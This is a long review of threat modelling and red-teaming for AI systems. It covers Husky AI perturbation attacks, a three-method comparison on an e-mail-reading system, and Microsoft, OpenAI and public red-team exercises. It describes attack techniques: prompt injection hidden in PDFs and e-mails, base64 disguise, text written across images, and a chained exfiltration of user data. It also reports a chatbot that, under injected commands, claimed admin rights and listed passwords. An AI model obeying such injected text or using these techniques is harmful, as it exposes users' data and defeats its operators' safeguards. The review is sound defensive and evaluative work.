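In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack writes that he would not generally expect a STRIDE-centred analysis to find perturbation attacks unless the analysts had special training. He discusses an example from a Microsoft list of machine-learning failures, in which an attacker adds noise to an X-ray image and the model's prediction changes from normal to abnormal. According to the list, the attacker needs no special privileges. Shostack sketched the system and disagreed, because the attacker would need permission to write to the hospital's image store to put the altered X-ray back.

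STRIDE is useful in the X-ray example because it leads analysts to examine tampering with the image store, and they might well restrict who can write to it. But the method would not show them that a little noise can reverse the model's answer, so they might think that only an obvious forgery could do harm.

Shostack also complained that the Microsoft guidance contained very little about bias, and that its emphasis on review questions could lead teams to put off threat modelling until just before launch. He suggested rewording the questions for teams still designing the system, so that "Are you training from user-supplied inputs?" would become "Will you be training from user-supplied inputs?"

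### Husky AI

In September 2020 Johann Rehberger, a security specialist, threat-modelled a system he had built and then attacked it. *Husky AI*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how he trained an image classifier on about 1,300 pictures of huskies and 3,000 other pictures. The classifier was right about 84 per cent of the time on images kept out of training. A user uploads a picture to a website, and the model returns a score between 0 and 1, where anything above 0.5 counts as a husky.

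Rehberger drew the system in Microsoft's threat-modelling tool, which proposed 96 threats. According to Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, the proposals were thorough but repetitive. He also went through the assets himself with STRIDE and chose nine threats to try out. One was that an attacker submits images by brute force until the model wrongly accepts one as a husky. He marked it "Not mitigated" and noted that limiting the number of requests would help.

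The threat model therefore included perturbation attacks, but this hardly refutes Shostack, because Rehberger had something like the special training that Shostack had in mind. He had been taking courses in machine learning and referred readers to Microsoft's list of machine-learning failures. He still had trouble fitting these attacks into STRIDE. He decided to call them spoofing, but his list of threats puts the brute-force attack under tampering. Marshall and colleagues compare some forms of perturbation to elevation of privilege and others to denial of service. An analyst who works through the six categories in order has no obvious point at which to think of perturbation. Some newer methods add categories instead, as *ASTRIDE* (2025) does for attacks specific to AI agents.

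Three days after the threat model, Rehberger began the attacks with three images, one all black, one all white and one of random pixels. The model classified the white image as a husky, along with many of the random ones, although he had expected to need many random images before one scored above 0.5. When he tried every shade from black to white, the model also classified between 30 and 40 of them as huskies. Embrace The Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series* recounts that he then retrained the model with such images marked as non-huskies. When he tested the retrained model on about 100,000 random images, the highest score was about 0.3.

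The retrained model could still be fooled. Rehberger had also limited how often anyone could query the website, so the next attack had to use few requests. In the *Machine Learning Attack Series* post on "smart" brute forcing, he took the highest-scoring of ten random images, at 0.24, and varied its colours. Within a few dozen queries he had an image that scored 0.81 and looked nothing like a dog. He retrained the model again, and the scores from this sequence of attacks fell below 0.001.

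Next, Rehberger started from a photograph of a plush rabbit, which the model gave a husky score of 0.0004. He blackened pixels at random and kept each change that raised the score. After 451 queries, the model classified the rabbit as a husky. He ran this attack directly on the model to avoid the request limit, but Embrace The Red estimates that it would have taken only a few hours through the website. With the model file, he could calculate which changes would raise the score fastest. This method raised the rabbit's score to nearly 0.9 in 40 rounds, with changes that were hard to see.

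The attacks showed that a blank white image was enough for a brute-force attack, that retraining would stop one method but not the next, and that a request limit would only delay an attacker. The threat model's entry on brute force included none of these details. Rehberger had accepted theft of the model file as a low risk, while noting that it would make fake husky images easier to create. The rabbit experiment showed how much easier the file makes this, which is a reason to reconsider the rating.

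Both steps missed an attack that Rehberger came across weeks later in a research paper. An attacker hides a small picture inside a large one, so that a person sees the large picture but the model, which works on a shrunken copy, receives the hidden one. Husky AI was already safe from this because, according to Embrace The Red, Rehberger had earlier replaced its image-resizing software, without knowing that the change would block the attack. Mauri and Damiani's 2022 table mentions such image-scaling attacks, but their 2021 version does not. Lists of this kind tend to follow published research, so they help little in finding attacks that nobody has published.

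Threat modelling also led Rehberger to a flaw that testing the classifier's answers would not have revealed. He had identified third-party libraries and development tools as possible routes for an attack, so he watched the tools he was using. He noticed that one, a Microsoft extension for writing Python programs, could run malicious code hidden in a notebook file. As he reports in *CVE 2020-16977* (2020), Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it.

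Husky AI is a small example to generalise from. Rehberger built the system, wrote the threat model and carried out the attacks, so he knew where to look. The classifier was a learning project that misclassified about one in six ordinary pictures, and a commercial model might well have rejected the white image. But the classifier's poor accuracy made the omission more significant, because even a severe weakness was missing from the threat model.

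A newer method, also called STRIDE-AI, includes attack tests. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, tried it on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' e-mails. Their threat model identified prompt injection as a likely danger. They then put 50 hostile prompts to the chatbot three times each and counted 80 per cent of the attacks as successful. After they cleaned up retrieved documents and marked e-mails as separate from the chatbot's instructions, the figure fell to 15 per cent. They caution that their risk scores, like DREAD's, rely heavily on the analyst's judgement. The 15 per cent figure also needs caution, because they describe no new attack designed to get around the changes, and Husky AI had looked secure after 100,000 random images until Rehberger tried a different method.

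## Three threat-modelling methods on one e-mail system

People who invent a threat-modelling method usually try it on their own example, which makes methods hard to compare. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three AI-specific methods to the same system, which a small or medium-sized firm owns and which reads customers' e-mails and writes market reports. They compared the threats they found with a widely used list of ten risk categories, nine of which applied to the system. One method covered three of the nine, and the other two covered four each. None of the methods covered the remaining five.

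### The system and the methods

A customer e-mails the firm and may attach a PDF. The system reads the message and the attachment, checks for duplicates, prepares the customer's records and generates a report for that customer. Its data flow diagram has ten processes, seven data stores, 27 data flows and two external parties. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues count three components that use language models, but they analyse four processes: reading PDFs, processing validated e-mails, preparing customer records and writing reports. The firm relies on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and does not develop its own models.

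The researchers chose the methods from a literature search that found 337 papers, eight of them suitable. Mauri and Damiani's STRIDE-AI was among the eight, but the researchers did not use it because it was meant for older kinds of machine learning.

The first method comes from *Threat Modeling of AI-as-a-Service Framework*, by Gülen, Tuna and colleagues at Ericsson (2024). The paper deals with AI services that future 6G phone networks might offer. Analysts draw a data flow diagram, sort the system's assets into data, model, environment and process, and look up a list of STRIDE threats for each group.

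*ADMIn* (attacks on dataset, model and input), by Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, starts from known attacks instead. Analysts take a ready-made diagram of how developers build and run a machine-learning system, delete the steps that do not apply and add any that are missing. They then go through the list of attacks for each step in the edited diagram. Kumar and colleagues tried this with the developers of two image classifiers, one for New Zealand's plants and animals and one for potholes. They ruled out prompt injection both times because neither classifier takes text prompts, and they did not test the method on a language model.

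*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) describes the third method, a software tool called ThreatFinderAI. Analysts draw the system with a set of 72 symbols for AI assets. The tool extracts the assets from the drawing and retrieves matching threats from existing catalogues. The analysts then keep the threats they consider relevant.

In an earlier, small user test of ThreatFinderAI, four experts analysed a healthcare platform by hand and found 44 threats. Seven people without cybersecurity knowledge then analysed it with the tool, and the experts judged that four of them, including a pharmacist, had identified all the relevant threats. This is a good result for beginners, but their task was easier than the experts' because the tool's catalogue of 96 threats included all 44 that the experts had found. A participant who drew every asset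 and accepted every suggestion would have had a recall of 100 per cent. If only the experts' 44 were real, that participant's precision would have been 44/96, or 46 per cent. Von der Assen and colleagues don't report precision, but they say that users still had to weed out less relevant threats.

### What the methods reached

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues measured coverage against the 2025 edition of the Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications, a list of common security risks published by OWASP, a non-profit foundation. The examples in the table are invented.

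| OWASP category | Example in the e-mail system | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Hidden text in a PDF changes what the report says | – | ✓ | ✓ |
| Sensitive information disclosure | One customer's data turns up in another's report | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Supply chain | An attacker tampers with a software library that the system uses | – | – | – |
| Data and model poisoning | An attacker corrupts data that shapes the model's behaviour | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
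| Improper output handling | Another program runs the model's output without checking it | – | – | – |
| Excessive agency | The model can delete customer records although it only needs to read them | – | – | – |
| System prompt leakage | A report reveals the developers' standing instructions to the model | – | – | – |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Does not apply | | | |
| Misinformation | A report contains invented market figures and the customer relies on them | – | – | – |
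| Unbounded consumption | Huge attachments stall the system or run up its costs | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Four out of nine is 44 per cent, but this is not comparable with the students' recall of 0.36 on the publishing system. The students' figure measured the share of individual threats found, whereas here a whole category counts as covered if the method found even one threat in it.

The score also does not account for false alarms. All three methods produced poisoning threats, although the firm trains no models of its own. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues count it as poisoning when manipulated data enters the workflow. If the term covered only altered training data, some of these threats might be false alarms.

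### Why they missed what they missed

The AI-as-a-Service method missed prompt injection because its list comes from earlier research on attacking machine-learning models. The list includes poisoning, stealing a model and working out what was in its training data, but not hidden instructions. The STRIDE categories would not easily have filled the gap. For spoofing, an analyst checks whether the sender of an incoming e-mail is genuine, and for tampering, whether anyone altered the message on the way. An unaltered e-mail from a real customer passes both checks even if it contains hidden instructions. Kumar and colleagues file prompt injection under elevation of privilege, since the attacker gains powers through the prompt, but an analyst has to know about the attack already to file it there.

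The omission also depends partly on how the researchers classified threats. The method does list evasion attacks, which Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe as manipulating outside inputs to change a model's behaviour or bypass its intended processing. Hidden instructions in a PDF do much the same. The researchers assigned a category only when the match was clear, and a more generous reader could have given this method four categories. The same reader might have given ADMIn a fifth, because its list includes an attack in which someone queries a model repeatedly to learn the rules it enforces, which is close to system prompt leakage. A difference of one category is therefore too small to rank the methods.

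ADMIn has other omissions because its three headings cover a model and its inputs, but hardly cover what happens to its outputs. The diagram includes a decision-making step after the model's output, but the only attack on outputs in the list is interception. If the e-mail system passed a model's output to another program that ran it unchecked, an analyst using ADMIn would have nowhere to record the problem.

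Excessive agency and misinformation are even harder to capture in a list of attacks, because they can do damage without an attacker. For example, a developer may have given the model more permissions than it needed, or an employee may have trusted a figure the model made up. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues want future methods to trace where a wrong answer could travel through a system and identify who is responsible for checking it.

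ThreatFinderAI's omissions are more surprising, since it draws on large catalogues, one of them from OWASP itself. But it retrieves threats only for the assets that someone has drawn, using symbols from a report that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published before ChatGPT came out. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues found that none of the three methods had explicit supply-chain elements, such as symbols for outside software libraries, so ThreatFinderAI had no supply-chain assets to retrieve threats for. It missed excessive permissions probably for a similar reason, because a permission is not an asset with its own symbol. Missing symbols do not explain every omission, since the tool can represent prompts but produced no threat about leaked system prompts.

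Analysts can also lose threats by filtering the tool's suggestions. Von der Assen and colleagues describe a law firm that was considering a language model to draft objection letters. The tool extracted ten assets from the drawing, and four remained after the team chose confidentiality as its main goal. The team set aside one of the four, case files from an outside company, as not directly critical, and focused on customer data. Another filter left three threats, all data leaks. Prompt injection was not among them, although the case files came from outside and could carry hidden instructions, including instructions to leak the customer data.

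### How much weight the comparison can bear

The study covered one system, and the researchers themselves decided which threats matched which category. They had no list of the system's real weaknesses and did not attack it, so nobody knows how many of the reported threats would have worked.

They also surveyed seven members of the firm's development team. The team rated ThreatFinderAI highest on all seven questions, including how little effort it would take to use regularly. All three methods scored lowest on threats that arise from how people use the system. One respondent called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". But the respondents had only read a report of the results, without applying any of the methods, so their ratings of effort were guesses.

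The checklist is the most awkward part of the comparison, because a team could have reached all nine categories by reading the Top 10 and skipping the methods. A threat-modelling method has to offer more, such as showing which process or data flow is exposed. The three methods did this to some extent. ThreatFinderAI, for example, placed possible leaks of sensitive information at all four processes and three outgoing flows. A checklist of categories cannot show whether those were the right places.

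OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the checklist on 3 August, soon after the study. According to SC Media, excessive agency now ranks third and supply chain fourth, behind prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure. The methods' scores would stay the same, but their omissions would now include two of the top four risks instead of one.

These rankings are mostly expert opinion. For the new edition, OWASP collected records of 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Respan, a software vendor, reports that this evidence counted for a quarter of the ranking and a vote by practitioners for three quarters. Prompt injection came first again despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The voters may have overrated it, or victims may seldom notice or report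 it.

MITRE ATLAS, one of the catalogues behind ThreatFinderAI, is much more detailed. In it, MITRE, a US research organisation, lists the goals and techniques of people who attack AI systems, along with real cases. MITRE (2026) used ATLAS to map attacks on OpenClaw, an agent that carries out tasks without continuous human oversight, and to identify the techniques attackers depend on.

ATLAS would give a finer measure of coverage than ten categories, but a less stable one. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives the number of techniques as 66 in September 2025, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* puts it at 84 by November. A threat model that included 33 of the original 66 would have dropped from 50 per cent coverage to 39 per cent in two months, with no change to the system or the analysis.

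### Newer methods and threat models written by language models

*ASTRIDE* adds a category to STRIDE for agent attacks, including prompt injection and getting an agent to misuse its tools. It also automates the analysis by having several language models that can interpret images examine a diagram of the system, then having another language model merge their answers into one threat model. The developers generated about 1,200 synthetic diagrams and trained the image models on two thirds of them. In one example, a model found only prompt injection before this training and found two further threats afterwards.

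The training clearly changed the answers, but the developers report no precision or recall, even though they set aside a sixth of the diagrams for testing. They also mention signs of overfitting, where a model does better on its training examples than on new ones. That is a concern because the tool's users will bring diagrams unlike the synthetic ones.

STRIDE-AI (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) keeps the six STRIDE categories but redefines them. Elevation of privilege, for example, becomes getting a model to ignore its safety training, and denial of service becomes exhausting its computing resources. The new definitions bring prompt injection into the threat model, so STRIDE can cover the attack if someone has already added it to the table.

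In one of their tests, a complaint about an order contained instructions disguised as system commands, and their e-mail-reading chatbot replied that it had made the angry customer an administrator and listed other users' passwords. Fewer attacks succeeded later, but that drop only measures how well the fixes worked against 50 prompts, not how many of the chatbot's weaknesses the threat model had missed.

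AegisShield uses a language model to draft threat models for organisations that cannot afford experts. In doctoral work on the tool, Grofsky (2025) compared more than 8,000 generated threats with 243 that experts had written in 15 case studies. The generated descriptions were easier to read than the experts' and, by an automatic measure, similar in meaning. The tool also linked 85.4 per cent of its threats to techniques in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks.

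This is weak evidence that the threats were right. There were about 33 generated threats for every expert one, so some close matches were likely, and similarity doesn't measure whether the rest were real. A clearly written threat that matches a known technique can still be wrong, for example if the system already has a safeguard against it.

Only their developers appear to have published tests of ASTRIDE, the 2026 STRIDE-AI and AegisShield. Some independent evidence exists for general-purpose language models, but on a narrower task. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025) gave five models the names of six threats to 5G phone networks and asked which STRIDE categories applied. Nearly all the answers put eavesdropping under information disclosure alone, while the reference answer also included spoofing and tampering because eavesdropping can lead to both.

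Some of the models' errors are debatable. For example, every model classified the impersonation of a network component as spoofing. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy marked this as wrong because they had classified the threat by its effect on users, whose private information the impostor could obtain. They acknowledge that other classifications may also be valid. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better. The experiment also did not test whether a model could find threats in a system's design, because the researchers supplied the threats.

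## Red-teaming commercial products: how an exercise is run

Red-teamers attack the product itself, whereas the three methods tried on the e-mail system produced lists of threats that nobody then tested. Microsoft has had a team attacking its AI systems since 2018, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team works. By October 2024 it had carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 products, some bare models and others complete applications built around a model. The team found that simple attacks often worked as well as sophisticated ones, and that ordinary flaws in the surrounding software still mattered. The paper does not give the total number of flaws the team found or missed, so it is better evidence of how people run these exercises than of how much the exercises find.

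### Choosing the harms and the attacker

A Microsoft red team considers what the system can do and where people will use it, then works backwards from the possible harms to the ways someone could cause them. The same language model might help a novelist or summarise patient records, and a failure with patient records could do much more harm.

A model's abilities also determine which attacks are worth trying. Large models can often read base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits, so an attacker can use it to disguise a forbidden request. A small model may not understand the disguised request, so testing this attack on it could waste the team's time.

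In some operations, testers posed as distressed chatbot users instead of attackers, including one who had lost a loved one and one who spoke of self-harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when an ordinary user receives it by accident than when someone has tricked the model into giving it. Such tests cover failures that occur without an attacker, which the methods used on the e-mail system mostly missed.

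OpenAI hires outside experts for some of its exercises. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, suggest using threat modelling to set priorities by asking of each area, "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" OpenAI's staff usually choose the initial priorities, and the outside testers can then add to them. Testers limited to the original list would miss whatever the threat modellers had missed. OpenAI therefore gives them open-ended instructions when it is looking for new risks, and fixed topics when it wants to test known ones. However, Feffer and colleagues warn that testers with vague instructions may find little that matters in real use.

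### Deciding on access

Testers can work through the public interface, as a customer would, or be given access that customers do not have. Ahmad and colleagues compare four versions of a system that a developer might give testers.

| What testers receive | What they can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model without safeguards | What the model is capable of before anyone restrains it | It behaves differently from the eventual product and is harder to use |
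| Unreleased model with some safeguards | Whether the model's own refusals hold up | Other protections are still missing |
| Unreleased model with safeguards in and around it | Whether filters and other outside protections work too | It may lack the live product's monitoring and enforcement |
| Released product | How the whole system holds up, including any connected tools | Users already have access to it |

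Findings from an early test can be out of date by the time of release, while a late test may find problems after they have reached the public. In a summary of its December 2024 workshop, CSET suggests giving testers versions of the product with and without safeguards. If an attack fails on both, the safeguards may not be the reason it failed.

The deepest access is to the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Rehberger used them to calculate his changes to the plush-rabbit photograph. Most commercial products do not give outsiders this access. Feffer and colleagues want organisers to ask whether the testers' resources match a real adversary's. By that standard, a test through the public interface can be realistic for a closed product, but it is too weak for a model whose weights anyone can download.

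A programming interface lets testers send many prompts automatically, while testing the consumer product shows more accurately what a user would experience.

### Recruiting the testers

Companies choose testers according to the harms they want to examine. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to areas such as the natural sciences and cybersecurity. For DALL-E 3, which generates images, it gave more weight to misinformation and bias. Microsoft relies on its in-house team but brings in specialists when the team cannot judge an answer.

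Testing in several languages is another reason to recruit people from outside the usual staff. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and found that refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other languages, although the models had been trained to refuse using only English examples. It is unclear whether refusals would carry over as well to languages with much less training data.

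Ahmad and colleagues argue that outside testers make the results more trustworthy because they have fewer conflicts of interest. Outsiders still have some, because an academic or business owner who sees an unreleased model gets a head start on competitors, which Ahmad and colleagues list as a risk of the method. Feffer and colleagues say in-house teams have a more serious conflict because they may never recommend blocking a release. Outsiders may be more willing to recommend this but often have no power to make it happen.

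### Attacking by hand

Much academic research on attacking models uses the model's weights to calculate an effective input. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that basic techniques often work as well, and sometimes better. In one operation, they tested a model that accepts images and text. It usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when they wrote the same kind of request across an image.

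They also cite an earlier study of phishing pages, fake websites that steal log-ins. Its researchers examined 100 pages that seemed designed to fool a machine-learning detector and found tricks such as cropped images and stretched logos.

More elaborate operations combined several simple steps. In one, the testers used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of a product's internal functions. They then used prompt injection to make the product write a script that called those functions. Running the script sent private user data out of the system. The testers had to understand how the model connected to the rest of the product, but they did not need access to the model's weights.

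This operation also addresses the complaint from Majumdar and colleagues that red-teaming has shrunk to looking for flaws in models, because a team that tested only the model would not have found the route to the user data. CSET's workshop summary similarly criticises most exercises for testing a model in isolation, although an application might also exchange data with a search engine or a weather service.

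Bullwinkel and colleagues publish no side-by-side success rates for simple and sophisticated attacks, so their comparison rests on experience. They say real attackers prefer simple methods because most models take little effort to jailbreak. That preference could change as models become harder to jailbreak, or as software makes sophisticated attacks easier to carry out.

### One finding, from scan to fix

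Microsoft's team describes every finding under the same headings. It divides each attack into tactics (its broad stages), techniques (the method used at each stage) and a procedure (the exact steps for repeating it). Where possible, the team names tactics and techniques using MITRE's ATT&CK and ATLAS catalogues. One example in the team's paper is a service that processes videos with generative AI.

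| Heading | What it records | In the video service |
|---|---|---|
| System | The product under test | An application that processes videos with generative AI |
| Actor | The person the team imitates | A hostile user |
| Tactics | The stages of the attack | Reconnaissance, getting in, gaining privileges |
| Techniques | The method for each stage | Scanning, exploiting a public-facing application, exploiting a flaw to gain privileges |
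| Procedure | The steps for repeating it | Scan the services, prepare a malicious file, upload it, watch the replies |
| Weakness | The flaw that makes it possible | Server-side request forgery |
| Impact | The resulting harm | The attacker gains privileges without authorisation |

The team scanned the services that the application used and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for converting video. The testers then prepared an m3u8 file, which normally lists the addresses of the pieces of a video but can also point to an address inside the company's network. When an attacker uploads such a file, the server sends a request to that internal address, an attack called server-side request forgery. The attacker cannot reach the address directly, but the server can, and its replies may reveal details of internal resources.

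The red team only had to identify the problem, because Microsoft leaves repairs to each product's developers. The developers installed a secure version of FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment with no network access. The isolation was arguably the better repair, because it would also limit the damage from future FFmpeg flaws. The published account does not mention a retest.

None of this depended on the AI model. An analyst using STRIDE might have suspected the upload route from a diagram, but would have had to check the installed software to learn that this version of FFmpeg was vulnerable. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention another conventional flaw, which outside researchers found in GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. An eavesdropper could reconstruct encrypted answers from the lengths of the word fragments sent to the user. The fault was in how the data was transmitted, so retraining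 the models would not have fixed it.

The same headings capture less when the weakness is in the model. The FFmpeg attack presumably works every time on the vulnerable version, but a prompt that produces a harmful answer once may not do so again. The team also may not know why the prompt worked or which similar prompts would. Microsoft therefore ran prompts such as "a secretary" and "a boss" 50 times each when it tested an image generator for gender bias, and people labelled the gender of the figures in the images.

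### Letting programs write the attacks

Repeating prompts by hand is slow, so Microsoft built PyRIT, a free tool that rewrites prompts, runs known attacks and scores the answers. The idea of using one language model to attack another goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), by Perez, Huang and colleagues, mainly at DeepMind. A language model wrote questions, the chatbot under test answered them, and a classifier flagged answers as offensive.

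At first, the attacking model received only a short prompt asking for a list of questions. It produced 500,000 different questions, of which 18,444, or 3.7 per cent, drew a reply that the classifier marked as offensive. Perez and colleagues then trained the attacking model by rewarding it for questions that drew such replies. Its success rate rose above 40 per cent, but most of its questions exploited the same weakness, with 78 per cent containing the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

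A version with a stronger penalty for straying from its earlier writing produced more varied questions. They were about as varied, and as effective at drawing offensive replies, as questions that paid human testers had written for an earlier dataset. But the people and the programs wrote different kinds of question, and 36 per cent of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19 per cent of the programs' questions. Perez and colleagues concluded that the two approaches complement each other.

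The classifier was a bigger limitation than the attacker. A person could weed out its false alarms, but nobody would review any harmful answers it missed, so even half a million questions would not help find a kind of harm it could not recognise.

By 2026, AI agents could run much of the exercise. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe a tool from their company, Dreadnode. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses among more than 45 kinds of attack, carries them out, scores the results and writes them up. Dheekonda, who also co-wrote the Microsoft paper, and his colleagues say this reduces the work "from weeks to hours".

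They measured the hours in a single run against Llama Scout, a model that Meta released in 2025. The agent pursued 68 goals with three kinds of attack and made 7,727 attempts in about three hours. They did not measure the weeks, because nobody did the same job by hand. They say a full assessment would take days, and acknowledge that they did not compare the agent's choices with an expert's. The run is good evidence that one person can now launch thousands of attempts in an afternoon without writing code, but it does not show how much expert time the tool would save.

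The reported success rate of 85 per cent also needs to be read with care. It matches 573 findings from 674 attacks, but the paper's breakdown of those attacks lists 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. Full and partial jailbreaks together total 421, or 62 per cent, so at least 152 of the findings must have come from attacks that the model refused. A single language model, Kimi K2, both wrote the attacks and judged the answers. Dheekonda and colleagues warn that automated judges can overestimate severity, and their tool lets people correct the scores.

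### Judging the answers and rating their severity

Microsoft's team uses language models as judges for simple questions, such as whether an answer contains hate speech. In specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, it does not trust the models and asks experts instead. When CSET surveyed red-teaming tools, it found nothing in their documentation about how reliable the AI judges were.

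Human judges also need scoring rules, and *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains how the data company Scale AI writes them before a test begins. Graders give each conversation one score for how harmful the request was and another for how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. They score the request before reading the answer, because a dangerous answer makes the request look more sinister. They also score the conversation as a whole, since an attacker may split a request for a harmful program into several innocent-looking pieces.

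The two scores together give the severity. If a model writes a working program that scans for security holes, Scale rates the problem as medium when the user wanted to check their own code and as critical when the user named a target. A refusal can also count as a failure, because most people who ask for help with security are defending something. If a team recorded only harmful answers, a model that refused every request would get the best score.

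Scale's published figures come from a simpler test than the one it recommends. Oathout and colleagues advise testing a model as an agent that writes and runs code, with experts judging what it builds. But in September 2026 they gave six models 1,849 fixed prompts and had a language model judge the answers. The worst, an open-weight model, produced violations on 44 per cent of the prompts, while the two best did so on under 1 per cent. Because the prompts were fixed, a persistent attacker might get more violations from all six.

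### Reporting what the team found

OpenAI asks its testers to record each prompt and answer, the kind of problem, its level of risk and their reasons for that rating. This gives the developer enough to reproduce and rank a finding, but the public usually sees much less. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises and found that the organisers of only three had published specific examples of harmful behaviour. One exercise released all of its 38,961 attacks. None published its full cost, which outsiders would need to know to plan a similar exercise.

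Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 104 research papers and found no agreed definition of red-teaming or of who should do it. They argue that presenting red-teaming as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. They are criticising public claims, and accept that companies may do effective work privately. They also say that in all six cases red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Red-teaming evidently finds real problems, but customers learn very little from a company's statement that it has red-teamed a product unless the company also explains what the testers tried.

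As a remedy, Feffer and colleagues offer questions for organisers, including which version to test, how much risk is acceptable and who will be responsible for repairs. Bullwinkel and colleagues present their headings as a step towards a common format. CSET's workshop summary proposes measuring how many characters or words a tester must change in a prompt to get it past each version of a model's safeguards.

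OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators state which claim they are testing, which safeguards were active, what tools and budget they had, and how they checked the result. The budget can affect results substantially. OpenAI cites a test of hacking ability by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which performance improved by up to 59 per cent when models could process 100 million word fragments instead of 10 million. A reader who did not know the budget could mistake the lower result for the limit of what a model can do. Evaluators are not obliged to follow these recommendations.

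### Fixing and retesting

Some findings clearly lead to changes. Testers of an early version of DALL-E found that "visual synonyms", innocent wording for things that look like forbidden content, could get sexual images past OpenAI's defences, and the company strengthened those defences before release. Testers of GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations, found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI added safeguards against this and a test for it.

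OpenAI also reuses its testers' prompts. After the DALL-E 3 exercise, it had GPT-4 write variations on some of them, and used the larger set to check whether the system refused or adequately rewrote forbidden requests. Retesting with such a set takes little effort, but it mostly checks for variations on attacks that somebody has already found. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of attacks and repairs. That takes more work, but it lets testers attack the repairs, which was how Rehberger kept getting past his retrained husky classifier.

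The companies chose these examples, and independent evidence is less encouraging. None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied led to a decision not to release the model. A developer may be able to repair a fault without cancelling the product, but the companies often gave too little detail for Feffer and colleagues to tell whether the repairs were sufficient.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, gives a broader count. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports by governments, academics and evaluation organisations on the most advanced AI models, and identified 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86 per cent, they found no public record of the company making a specific and proportionate change in response.

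The 86 per cent of findings counted as having no response may include some that companies repaired silently, because Casper and colleagues counted a response only if the company had publicly described the change and explicitly linked it to the finding. They also included all kinds of outside evaluation, not just red-teaming. Still, users cannot rely on a repair that nobody has disclosed, and outside testers cannot easily check it.

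Governments seldom intervened. Casper and colleagues looked for effects on policy from a wider set of 211 findings and found them in 40 cases, only one of which involved binding action. They suggest formal procedures, modelled on the oversight of food, drugs and transport, for companies to respond to findings and for others to verify the repairs. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI two years earlier, had also called for outsiders to set thresholds for the risks red-teamers discover, and for ways to hold developers accountable for them.

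## Public red-teaming exercises: what many testers add

Company red teams are usually small and seldom publish detailed findings. Public exercises recruit many more people, often volunteers, and may publish what they find. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three public exercises that the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran with government bodies in late 2024, and argues that most countries developing AI could do the same. The exercises covered languages and kinds of harm that company teams may miss. They also produced thousands of claimed failures that somebody had to judge, and their published results do not show whether a second group of testers would have found the same ones.

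### Three exercises in late 2024

The first exercise was part of Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a NIST testing programme. Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 people did. In September and October 2024, they tried to make a TV guide reveal spoilers, a meal planner give harmful food advice, and a travel adviser give false information, such as directions for driving from San Diego to Honolulu. Kennedy and colleagues mention three language models, while Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describing the pilot for NIST, count seven applications from five organisations. Some applications may have shared a model.

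The harmless topics stood in for serious ones. Spoilers, for example, represented private or dangerous information. NIST (2025) also counted withholding permitted information as a failure, so the TV guide could not pass by refusing to discuss television.

NIST tested the same applications with fixed prompts and with ordinary users. It combined annotators' labels and testers' ratings into scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning a greater risk of invalid or unreliable answers. It published three examples.

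| Application | Fixed prompts | Red-teamers | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel adviser | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The red-teamers produced the highest score for only one of the three systems. The comparison is rough because each kind of test used a somewhat different set of questions. But the meal planner did worse on eight scripted prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs than in the other kinds of test, so a short fixed test is still worth running when many people are red-teaming.

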